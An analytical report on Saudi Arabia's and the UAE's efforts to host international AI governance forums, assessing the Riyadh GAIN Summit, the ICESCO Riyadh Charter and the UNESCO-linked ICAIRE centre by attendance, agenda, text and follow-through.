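# Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the contest to host global AI governance

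## What is convening power, and where is AI governed internationally?

The United Arab Emirates is to host the international AI summit in 2028. The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and go to Geneva in 2027, where the UAE will be co-chair. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, announced this in February 2026 in a text that Sharjah 24 published as *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). Swiss president Guy Parmelin also named the UAE as the 2028 host, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

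In September 2026, Saudi Arabia hosted UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Riyadh. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, ran the meeting with the Saudi government, and government officials, technology firms and researchers attended, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026).

Saudi Arabia and the UAE, two neighbouring monarchies, both want to host international discussions of rules for AI. Prestige is clearly part of what they gain. It is much harder to tell whether a host can also change what governments and companies do about the most serious risks from AI, and examining that question properly requires a few definitions.

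### Convening power and its four levels

Convening power is the ability to bring governments, firms and experts to one's own meeting and to shape what they discuss there. Attendance is much easier to see than influence. A photograph of ministers on a stage shows that they came, but not who wrote the programme or whether any of them changed a policy afterwards.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse (such as using a model to help make a biological weapon), accident, or people losing control of the system. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also reported that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the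 world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites both findings. That leaves about a tenth of this computing power for everybody else, including the Gulf. A host that hopes to reduce catastrophic risk therefore has to influence decisions made mostly elsewhere, by a handful of companies and two governments.

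A host can matter at four levels:

1. Attendance, or who comes. It makes a difference whether a country sends its leader or a deputy, whether the firms that build frontier models turn up, and whether the United States and China are both there.
2. Agenda, or what the programme covers and what it leaves out.
3. Text, or what the declaration or summary says at the end, and in particular whether it holds any promise specific enough for an outsider to check later.
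4. Follow-through, or what anyone does afterwards: a law, a budget, a new institute, a test that a company would not otherwise have run.

Gains in attendance alone are reputational. Gains in agenda, text or follow-through are influence.

Reputation has some value, and governments are open about wanting it. Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan, the Saudi culture minister, said that hosting the UNESCO forum reflects the kingdom's "advanced position on the international stage", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia's Global Standing, Culture Minister Says* (2026). High attendance is decent evidence for that claim about standing, but poor evidence for anything further along the list.

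Whoever draws up a meeting's programme decides how much time each subject gets, and the UN's experience suggests that this choice matters. Before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for poorer countries with computing power, data and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. Both are reasonable subjects for a two-day meeting, but a host that simply follows the preferences of the governments it has invited will probably end up with a meeting about capacity-building.

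It is hard to credit any of this to a host, because topics recur whoever is hosting and diplomats copy much of each declaration from the last one. A passage on safety counts as the host's influence only if there is some reason to think that another host would have left it out or worded it more weakly. The same test applies to follow-through, since a law may come years after a summit and have many other causes.

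The Bletchley summit is a useful test of the scheme because Soliman (2023), in *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape*, assessed it a month later for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. The British did very well on attendance. They got China to come, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, could present himself as a global statesman. They also set the agenda, which dealt with longer-term risks. The text, the Bletchley Declaration, was weaker. Soliman found that it lacked specific policy goals, and he expected the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI to matter far more.

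That last judgement now looks partly wrong. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the EU has since delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Governments at the second summit, in Seoul, agreed to link up their AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks), and that network still meets. The declaration is still not a strong document, but a non-binding text can lead to some action even while binding rules are delayed or revoked, so it is worth scoring legal force and follow-through separately.

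### The forums and what they can bind

None of the forums listed below can give orders to companies or, in practice, to governments. They differ in who belongs, who sets the agenda, and how awkward it is for members to ignore what they have agreed to.

The AI summit series is the loosest of them. It rests on no treaty, and governments that sign a summit declaration make a political promise with no penalty for breaking it. This leaves the host a lot of room to shape the summit. The Swiss government has already set the dates of the fifth summit (21 and 22 June 2027), its theme and its two priorities, which are the opportunities of AI and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Earlier hosts also steered the series towards their own concerns.

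The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has very wide membership but hardly any role for a host country. The UN General Assembly set it up in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York, so no other capital can bid for it. The president of the General Assembly invites one representative of a developed country and one of a developing country to act as co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary at the end. The mandate excludes military AI. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas". The General Assembly may then decide whether the Dialogue continues.

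The first session drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. (Tanner and colleagues have all 193 member states at the table. All 193 could have come.)

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The UN General Assembly requires their annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The panel's first co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, saying these would politicise the evidence. Any influence the panel has will come through agendas, because a government finds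 it harder to keep a risk off the programme once the UN's own experts have documented it.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the most widely accepted text. It was adopted by 193 countries in 2021, according to *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026) from IRCAI, a research centre in Slovenia that works with UNESCO. The Recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO can help its members carry it out and compare their progress. DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the forum that met in Riyadh exists largely for that purpose. UNESCO also endorses "category 2 centres", which are institutes that a member state sets up and pays for and that are not legally part of UNESCO. One of these, the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), is in Riyadh.

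The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles in 2019, including one on "robustness, security and safety". The principles are an OECD recommendation, which has no legal force but is a political commitment that other adherents expect a country to try to honour, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. Countries outside the OECD can sign up too, and Saudi Arabia did so in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). In February 2026 it also joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which the OECD now runs as its wider AI partnership and which has 46 member countries plus the European Union. The UAE is not on the list of members in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

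The G20 brings together the leaders of the largest economies. Saudi Arabia is a member, but the UAE is not. The G20's AI Principles of June 2019 drew on the OECD's AI principles. G20 leaders can make commitments in a communiqué, but the group cannot enforce them.

Of the forums discussed here, the network of AI safety institutes is closest to the technical work on frontier AI, and the only one whose members' staff test advanced models as their job. It has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of testing. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to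 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, AISI. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE is a member. In 2026 the network finished its first guidance on good practice, which advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's full abilities. The guidance is voluntary, but non-member states have no say in how the members agree to test models.

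Rules with legal force come from elsewhere, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which has provisions for reporting AI incidents. The American federal government has so far favored voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give officials up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release and expressly rules out any licensing requirement, as Tanner and colleagues describe. New international groups are also forming. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, and the United States has gathered 24 signatories for Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.

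### Who acts for the two states

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), whose president is Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, is Saudi Arabia's main convenor. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its board, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum*, so SDAIA has direct access to the country's leadership. It organised the UNESCO forum with ICAIRE. It also runs the Global AI Summit (GAIN Summit) in Riyadh, a Saudi government event outside the international series. SDAIA has postponed the fourth summit from September 2026 to September 2027, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026). The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology handles much of the kingdom's technology policy. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, builds data centres and Arabic-language models.

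The UAE's best-known figure is Omar Sultan Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. He spoke for the government when it announced the 2028 summit (Middle East AI News, *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*). The country's leading AI company is G42, in Abu Dhabi. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told a Dubai conference in October 2026 that the UAE could remake itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). The other main institutions are two research bodies in Abu Dhabi: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon family of language models, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI).

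The Saudi and Emirati states both invite the world to discuss AI and have a large commercial stake in it. Britain, France and India have had such interests too. The main difference in the Gulf is that ministries, companies and ruling families are more closely linked.

### Reading the sources

Much of the news about these events comes from the two governments. The Saudi Press Agency (SPA) and the UAE's WAM are state agencies, and newspapers close to the governments often print their copy unchanged. Arab News' *Global Forum on Ethics of AI to be held in Riyadh* (2026) ran under SPA's byline, and Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* under WAM's. The agencies use recognisable stock phrases, writing that events "reinforce" a "position" as a "global hub" before the events have taken place.

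Attendance figures need care. Before the UNESCO forum, SPA announced that 194 countries would take part, in a report Riyadh Daily published as *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics*. That number matches UNESCO's entire membership, which suggests that it counts invitations. On the opening day, Xinhua's Arabic report, *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), gave 1,200 participants and more than 100 speakers, but no number of countries. The Xinhua report is not really an independent check either, because Xinhua is China's state news agency and the report credits SPA for some of its information.

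State agencies are reliable enough on dates, job titles and what their own officials said to be used here without further comment. Claims about turnout, prestige or results are attributed to whoever made them, and count as evidence of influence only where a source outside the two governments or a publicly available document supports them.

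## What has Riyadh's Global AI Summit produced?

SDAIA has held the GAIN Summit three times, in 2020, 2022 and 2024. It began as two afternoons online and is now close to a trade fair, where companies have signed dozens of memoranda. The summit has produced much less on rules for AI, mainly the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World, which was launched in 2024 and has had little visible effect so far. SDAIA also claims that discussions at the first summit led to the UN's advisory body on AI, but this gets the order of events backwards.

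### The three editions

The first summit took place online on 21 and 22 October 2020 and was tied to Saudi Arabia's presidency of the G20 that year. In the Global AI Summit's *Summit Program* (2020), SDAIA promised senior officials from "AI-leading countries" and the chief executives of some of the world's largest AI companies, but named only its own president, Alghamdi, as a speaker. On the second day, SDAIA signed a memorandum with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, to make good AI practices more widely available, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia announces collaboration with ITU to support global AI cooperation* (2020).

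Riyadh hosted the second summit in September 2022. Two years later, the result Alghamdi still mentioned was the Elevate Initiative, a training programme that he said had reached women from 28 countries. The programme may well be worthwhile, but it does not affect how anyone governs AI.

The third edition, from 10 to 12 September 2024, was far bigger. Just before it opened, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Global AI Summit Brings Together Experts, Decision-Makers in Riyadh* reported 456 speakers from 100 countries and an expected 32,000 attendees. SDAIA's closing press release, carried by the Australian news agency AAP as *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action* (2024), put turnout at more than 30,000 over three days, with 150 sessions and 3.7 million views of the live stream. In the closing speech, Esam Al-Wagait, who runs SDAIA's National Information Center, counted 465 "speakers and participants",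 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Concludes GAIN Summit in Riyadh with Local, Int'l Agreements*. This may be 456 with two digits swapped. The turnout figures all come from the organiser, but they are consistent with one another.

An outside witness confirms the summit's scale, though not the numbers. In *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy*, the foreign-policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy described a cavernous hall where robots poured tea and American and Chinese technology companies pitched their products and announced memoranda with the Saudi government. Riyadh brought together companies from both of the leading AI powers, which not every host can do, but they seem to have come largely to sell their products.

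The government side is harder to assess. Asharq Al-Awsat's *GAIN Summit Kicks off in Riyadh Under Patronage of Saudi Crown Prince* reports that the opening drew ministers, foreign officials, members of the royal family and ambassadors accredited to the kingdom. The ambassadors' attendance is weak evidence of convening power because they already live in Riyadh.

SDAIA counted more than 80 agreements and memoranda in 2024. The ones that it and its officials singled out, together with the 2020 memorandum, divide fairly cleanly into business and governance:

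| Year | Partner | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ITU | Sharing good AI practices | Cooperation with a UN agency |
| 2024 | Microsoft Arabia | Arabic language models | Commercial |
| 2024 | IBM | A centre for generative AI | Commercial |
| 2024 | Nvidia | Computing infrastructure, with 5,000 graphics processors | Commercial |
| 2024 | ITU | A framework for measuring countries' readiness for AI | Cooperation with a UN agency |
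| 2024 | OECD | Work with its AI observatory | Cooperation with an international body |
| 2024 | UNESCO | Category 2 status for ICAIRE | Institution |
| 2024 | ICESCO | The Riyadh Charter | Governance text |

The commercial agreements are the most concrete results, since an outsider could in principle count five thousand processors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were building many of the most capable models in 2024, are not on the list of partners. Microsoft and Nvidia matter a great deal to frontier AI, but their deals concern what Saudi Arabia would buy or build and include no reported promise about how either company tests or releases its models.

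### Was catastrophic risk on the programme?

No session title at the 2020 summit referred to accidents, dangerous capabilities or people losing control of AI systems. Hardly any government was holding meetings on those subjects then, so it would be unfair to make much of this. SDAIA gave two of the eight programmed hours to AI governance, including a panel called "The G20 and AI: From Principles to Action" and a ten-minute talk on a central global framework for AI, "Towards an International AI Regime". Two longer discussions elsewhere in the programme were "Misuse vs. Missed Use: The Ethics Question", on how governments could stay relevant and ethical as AI spread, and "We the Cyborgs".

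The September 2024 summit came ten months after the Bletchley summit and four months after the Seoul summit, yet Saudi officials in Riyadh mostly discussed more familiar risks. Alghamdi's opening speech dealt with forgery by generative AI and the shortage of AI talent. In a session called "Empowering Society through AI Driven Technology", Abdullah Al-Swaha, the communications and technology minister, listed three challenges: hardware that uses a lot of energy, memory and storage, and models that give false or biased answers. SDAIA also issued guidelines on deepfakes. The Charter's launch had its own session, "Strategic Governance of AI between Legislation and Ethics", according to The Manila Times (2024).

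Neither SDAIA's closing release nor the reported parts of Al-Wagait's speech include any result on frontier safety, though someone may have spoken about catastrophic risk in one of the 150 sessions. Winter-Levy watched a digital avatar named "Artificial Superintelligence One" sing John Lennon's "Imagine" on stage with a young boy.

### The Riyadh Charter

The Charter is the summit's main governance text, but the idea for it came from the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO). ICESCO has 53 member states, is based in Rabat, and is roughly the Islamic world's equivalent of UNESCO. In December 2022, its Executive Council told its staff to write a charter on AI that would also cover the metaverse.

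ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) describes how the charter was drafted. Staff surveyed existing texts, including the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD principles, and held workshops with experts in September 2023. They presented the project in Riyadh in May 2024, then held regional workshops in Muscat in July, with participants from 23 member states, and in Rabat on 29 and 30 August. ICESCO credits SDAIA with helping to finalise the text. ICESCO (2024) reported that its director-general, Salim AlMalik, announced the launch of the charter, now renamed the Riyadh Charter, at the GAIN Summit on 11 September. The Rabat workshop had ended twelve days earlier, leaving little time to absorb comments from Africa and Latin America.

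ICESCO wanted a text that reflected Islamic values and the central role of the family, because it thought that existing charters called themselves universal while ignoring local cultures. It also wanted a narrower one, about AI in education, science and culture. Its account of the Charter groups the principles by what they apply to:

- General principles include relevance, resilience and "precautionary prudence", meaning that people should introduce AI cautiously to avoid unintended harm.
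- Principles for design include human dignity, fairness, well-being and solidarity.
- Principles for conduct describe the virtues that developers and users should have, such as wisdom and competence.
- Principles for governance include human control over AI systems, accountability, and compensation for people whom AI harms.

ICESCO also promoted a principle of "truth and authenticity", which it considered more demanding than transparency. Most of the recommendations aim to build capacity through training, digital literacy, a network of research centres and an annual conference of ministers. At the launch, AlMalik also announced a committee to monitor AI and a plan with SDAIA to train 25,000 young people.

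In December 2025, when ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to implement the Charter, ICESCO (2025) gave a rather different list of its principles: fairness and integrity, privacy and security, safety and reliability, transparency (including whether people can explain a system's results), accountability, humanity, and benefits to society and the environment. These seven are very nearly the headings of the AI ethics principles that SDAIA published for Saudi Arabia in 2022. SDAIA seems to have brought its national principles into a text for 53 countries, either while finalising the Charter or while planning how to carry it out. If so, this is the best evidence in the summit's history that the Saudi host influenced a text. The influence is still modest, because most of these principles appear in some form in nearly every AI ethics document, and another host would probably have produced a similar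 list.

The parts of the Charter relevant to catastrophic risk are human control, precaution, and reliability and safety. A government could build on these, but ICESCO describes no test that a developer must run, no capability that should stop a release and no duty to report an incident. It also said that the Charter was not an attempt to infringe on academic, industrial or commercial freedom.

### Who adopted the Charter, and has anyone used it?

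ICESCO's Executive Council endorsed the Charter in Tunis in February 2025. According to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025), which relied on the Saudi Press Agency, all 53 member states attended and approved it unanimously. The agency called it a milestone. ICESCO (2025) mentions the endorsement in half a sentence, after amendments to its staff regulations and compensation fund rules.

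ICESCO's General Conference, its highest body, was originally meant to adopt the Charter as well. The conference met in Kazan, Russia, in May 2026, although the Council had earlier agreed that Saudi Arabia would host it. ICESCO (2026) reports that the conference approved every document before it but does not name the Charter among them, so it is unclear whether the conference adopted it.

Adoption by the conference would probably change little in practice. The Council's 2022 decision only "calls on" member states to support the Charter. ICESCO has described no ratification process that would make the Charter law in a member state, and no penalty for ignoring it.

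Most of the activity since then has come from ICESCO and SDAIA themselves. Besides their agreement of December 2025, ICESCO launched an Islamic World AI Index in Baku. SDAIA's spokesperson said the index would turn the Charter's principles into indicators of countries' readiness and progress in adopting AI, according to Leaders MENA's *Riyadh Charter Launches Islamic World AI Readiness Index*. This could matter because governments care about their place in rankings. But a country can presumably do well on readiness and adoption by using more AI, even if it doesn't use it more safely. The Charter has also won some religious backing. Participants at a session of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of Islamic jurists, praised it as a moral compass, according to the abstract of the Charter's publication in an academic journal, *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic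 World* (2026).

No published account names a member state that has changed a law, a budget or a curriculum because of the Charter. In January 2026, at a conference in Riyadh, AlMalik was still calling on education ministries to include its principles in their plans (ICESCO, 2026). After less than two years, that isn't strong evidence of failure, since governments are slow and some may have acted quietly, but the unanimous vote is so far evidence only of agreement.

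### Did the first summit lead to the UN advisory body?

At the opening of the 2024 summit, Alghamdi listed among SDAIA's achievements that talks at the first summit had led to the creation of a UN-affiliated AI advisory body, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's paraphrase. This would be a large achievement if it were true, because the High-level Advisory Body on AI went on to recommend an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and the UN General Assembly set up versions of both in 2025.

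The UN proposal for an advisory body on AI predates the first GAIN Summit, so the summit can't have prompted it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued his plan for international cooperation on digital technology on 11 June 2020, according to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. One of the plan's proposals, as summarised in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, was to create "a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation". The first GAIN Summit opened more than four months later.

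The UN proposed the advisory body before Saudi Arabia hosted a round table on it, as the kingdom's own press release from October 2020 makes clear. The release, published as Zawya's *The Kingdom hosts consultative meeting to discuss a proposed UN advisory body*, calls the body "UN-proposed" and says Guterres had already announced that he meant to start discussions on forming it. It names four participating countries: Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and Ethiopia. A UN official, Yu Ping Chan, opened the session by presenting Guterres's vision for the body. Asharq Al-Awsat's *KSA Hosts Discussion on UN Advisory Body for Artificial Intelligence* also attributed the proposal to the UN at the time.

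The Riyadh round table was one of the early conversations about an idea that the UN already had. There is also little sign that it helped turn the proposal into a real body, which would have made Alghamdi right in a weaker sense. Guterres formed the body only in October 2023, three years later, and IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* traces it to the 2020 roadmap without mentioning Riyadh. ChatGPT came out in between, and the alarm that followed is a much more likely reason for the timing.

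SDAIA's other claim about the UN is better supported. Alghamdi said that SDAIA had hosted a major consultation for the UN with more than 50 countries. This was the GAIN Assembly, held in May 2024 separately from the September summit. SDAIA organised it with ICESCO and the UN advisory body, according to ICESCO (2024). The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists the assembly in its annexes under 14 May, with "53 countries, 4 regions".

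The consultation did take place, and the UN included it in its list. But that list has 47 entries for the first five months of 2024, including meetings in Berlin, Brussels, Macau and Silicon Valley. The attendance figure of 53 is also the number of ICESCO's member states, so it may reflect the organisation's membership rather than actual attendance. ICESCO's report of the assembly is mostly about its own draft charter and the future of jobs. It does not show which recommendations the participants wanted from the UN, so nobody can trace any line in the UN's final report back to Riyadh.

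### The fourth edition

In November 2025 SDAIA announced that the next summit would run from 15 to 17 September 2026, again under the crown prince's patronage, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025). SDAIA expected government leaders and the heads of major technology companies to attend. The summit was to be held at the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center, as in 2024, Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia to host fourth Global AI Summit in 2026* (2025) reported.

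On 6 August 2026, less than six weeks before the opening, SDAIA postponed the summit to 7–9 September 2027. According to Arab News, SDAIA said the summit's international partners, whom it did not name, had jointly asked for more consultation on the programme because AI was developing so quickly. No other explanation for this postponement is on record.

SDAIA's reason for the delay is plausible, since a programme written early in 2026 would have looked dated by the autumn. It is also a bit odd, because organisers of technology conferences usually deal with fast-moving news by changing the speakers, and a year's delay means another year of news. Riyadh did host UNESCO's AI ethics forum in September 2026, and Xinhua reported its opening. The United Nations' *4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists the planned dates as 14 to 17 September, so the forum would have overlapped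 with the summit. If SDAIA's account is accurate, foreign partners have more say over the summit's agenda than its publicity suggests.

### The summit's score

Even if SDAIA's attendance totals are too high, the summit drew a very large crowd, and companies from the United States and China attended. But there is no evidence that the people who decide how frontier models are built and tested came to discuss those decisions.

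SDAIA owns the summit, so it has had more freedom over the agenda than the host of almost any intergovernmental meeting. It has focused mainly on AI adoption, investment, Arabic-language models and general ethics. The summit has produced little on frontier safety, and at least in 2024 this was SDAIA's choice.

The summit's record on producing texts is middling. The Riyadh Charter has the backing of an organisation of 53 states, and SDAIA probably influenced its wording, but it contains no promise about advanced models that an outsider could check. SDAIA's closing release in 2024 gave the summit's "key output" as "the need for governments and policy makers to take global action", a need that existed before the summit.

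Follow-through is strongest where money or buildings are involved, as with the Nvidia agreement and ICAIRE. The Charter has so far led to an index and an implementation agreement between its two sponsors. No government or company is known to have changed what it does about catastrophic risk because of a GAIN Summit.

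## What authority does the UNESCO-linked ethics centre in Riyadh have?

ICAIRE has no authority over any government or company. It can train officials, publish research and advise countries that ask for help, and it can use UNESCO's name when it does. That is still more than most summits produce, because a permanent centre keeps working after the event ends. How much the UNESCO connection matters depends on rules that news reports about the centre mostly leave out.

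### How an institute gets the UNESCO label

UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, adopted detailed rules for category 2 centres in November 2013. UNESCO's *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres* (2016) sets out the procedure:

1. One or more member states propose a centre. It may already exist or still be at the planning stage, but its work has to reach beyond one country.
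2. UNESCO's Director-General carries out a feasibility study at the proposing side's expense. The study covers the centre's finances, any overlap with similar institutes, and whether UNESCO's staff could cope with coordinating another one. It also includes a draft agreement and has to explain any departure from the standard text, according to UNESCO (2016).
3. The Executive Board, a smaller body of 58 member states, looks at proposals once every two years, just before the General Conference meets, and makes a recommendation.
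4. The General Conference passes a resolution that grants the status and authorises the Director-General to sign an agreement.
5. UNESCO and the host government sign the agreement for a fixed term of up to six years.
6. At least six months before the term runs out, the Director-General reviews the centre's work. The Executive Board then decides whether to renew.

The label leaves most decisions with the host:

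| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Granting the label | UNESCO's General Conference |
| Renewing or ending it | UNESCO's Executive Board, though the host can also withdraw |
| Conditions for using UNESCO's name and logo | UNESCO |
| Quality of joint publications | UNESCO, through its usual review |
| Director, budget and programme of work | The centre's own governing body |
| Running costs | The host state or other funders |

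UNESCO has a full seat on the governing body, and the centre may ask the Director-General's opinion of a candidate for director. The centre must report to UNESCO every two years. UNESCO accepts no legal or financial liability for what the centre does and cannot pay its administrative costs, although it can hire the centre for particular projects. The host pays for UNESCO's representative to attend board meetings.

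So UNESCO has one voice among several on the board, and it can threaten to withdraw its name. That threat looks weak. UNESCO's *217 EX/Decisions* (2023) records that in October 2023 the Executive Board considered seven existing centres whose status was up for renewal. The Board renewed a Bulgarian centre for eight years and extended the other six, in several cases because the renewal process was running late. Peru was so far behind that the Board asked the General Conference to backdate its centre's status. One session is a small sample, but a host would probably have to neglect its centre quite badly to lose the label.

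The eight-year term also shows that the rules have changed since 2013. By 2023 the Board was applying a newer strategy, which the General Conference had adopted in 2019. It comes with a model agreement between UNESCO, the government and the centre.

### How ICAIRE got it

The Saudi cabinet approved the creation of ICAIRE on 25 July 2023, according to Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status* (2023). UNESCO's Executive Board, on which Saudi Arabia then had a seat, recommended the centre in October. The General Conference approved it on 16 November, according to Economy Middle East.

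ICAIRE received its UNESCO label less than four months after the cabinet decision. Other institutes have had more of a record when they joined UNESCO's network. The French-backed Office for Climate Education, for example, began in 2018 and joined later, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *The Office for Climate Education becomes a UNESCO Category 2 Centre*. With ICAIRE, UNESCO was mostly endorsing a plan and a wealthy sponsor. UNESCO's rules permit this and may also explain the hurry, because Saudi Arabia would probably have had to wait until 2025 if it had missed the October session.

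The Board's decision was modest. According to UNESCO, the Board welcomed the Saudi proposal "with a focus on the Arab States region" (translated from the Arabic) and stressed the value of cooperation in building skills and institutions for AI ethics. The text also recalls a commitment to Agenda 2063, the African Union's development plan, although Saudi Arabia is not in Africa. The reference has some relevance because several Arab states are, but the same sentence appears in the preceding decision, on an AI centre in Morocco, so the wording seems to have been reused. The Saudi decision, unlike the Moroccan one, notes no differences from UNESCO's model agreement, which suggests that ICAIRE accepted the standard terms.

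The Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes this decision much more grandly. Its article *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* says the General Conference "selected" Saudi Arabia "to lead the global AI ethics agenda", but the Board did not recommend giving the country that role. The article also calls ICAIRE the first category 2 centre in the world for AI ethics. That may be true, but only because the older centre in Slovenia and the Moroccan one, which the Board recommended at the same session, cover AI more generally. UNESCO has more than 100 category 2 centres, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*.

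The agreement followed on 10 September 2024, the first day of the GAIN Summit. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, signed for UNESCO. Alghamdi signed for the Saudi government and also chaired the board of ICAIRE, the third party to the agreement, according to Alriyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center*.

The Saudi cabinet did not approve ICAIRE's statute, which sets out the centre's powers in Saudi law, until 2026. Its 23 articles give the centre legal personality and let it open branches abroad, sell technical advice, charge fees, accept donations and join international organisations, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center*. Under the statute, the centre's activities cover all UNESCO member states, a much wider scope than the Board's focus on the Arab region. Saudi Arabia can authorise ICAIRE to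 offer its services worldwide, but no other country is obliged to use them.

If ICAIRE's agreement runs for eight years, like the Bulgarian centre's renewed one, UNESCO will not have to decide formally on its future until about 2032.

### Who runs the centre, and what it has produced

Saudi announcements regularly mention ICAIRE's "financial and administrative independence". The centre is independent of UNESCO, as the rules require, but its independence from the Saudi government is much more doubtful. The president of SDAIA chairs the centre's board, which appoints the director and approves the budget under UNESCO's rules. The crown prince chairs SDAIA's board. The Saudi contact point's entry for ICAIRE in the OECD's database of AI policies, *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), lists SDAIA as the responsible organisation. The centre seems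 unlikely to publish a report that would embarrass SDAIA.

Abdulrahman Habib is the centre's president, according to ICAIRE. Reports on the statute give no budget, staff numbers or full list of board members, so it is hard to tell whether ICAIRE is a substantial research institute or a small office.

ICAIRE's work so far consists of training, reference material and a little research. Asharq Al-Awsat lists three main initiatives, which are Elevate, the training programme for women that came out of the 2022 GAIN Summit, an International AI Olympiad, and a multilingual dictionary of data and AI terms. Elevate is older than the centre, so at least part of ICAIRE's programme is existing SDAIA work under a new name. UNESCO's name may help Elevate recruit abroad, but listing it as a separate achievement for both SDAIA and ICAIRE would count the same programme twice.

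According to ICAIRE, the dictionary defines terms in Arabic, English and French, and the centre also offers courses and an "AI Radar", which sorts new AI technologies into ones to use, try out, assess or watch. A shared vocabulary may be more useful than it sounds, because much of the technical language of AI began in English, and an Arab ministry that wants to regulate, say, the evaluation of models needs an agreed Arabic term to put in the law. Whoever supplies the standard term has some influence over how officials understand the problem. This influence is slow and rather weak, but few other bodies are competing for it.

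The centre's most visible research is *AI and Energy: The Future of Data Centers in Saudi Arabia*, which ICAIRE says it wrote with KAPSARC, a Saudi energy think tank. The subject matters to a country that wants to export computing power, but it is an odd showpiece for a centre with an international mandate in ethics.

ICAIRE has also held a series of meetings with Arab countries. Alriyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Discusses Ethical Use of AI with Arab Countries* reported that the centre called for clear standards for applying AI ethics and urged the relevant authorities to adopt them. The centre has no power to require this, and the article does not report whether any authority adopted the standards.

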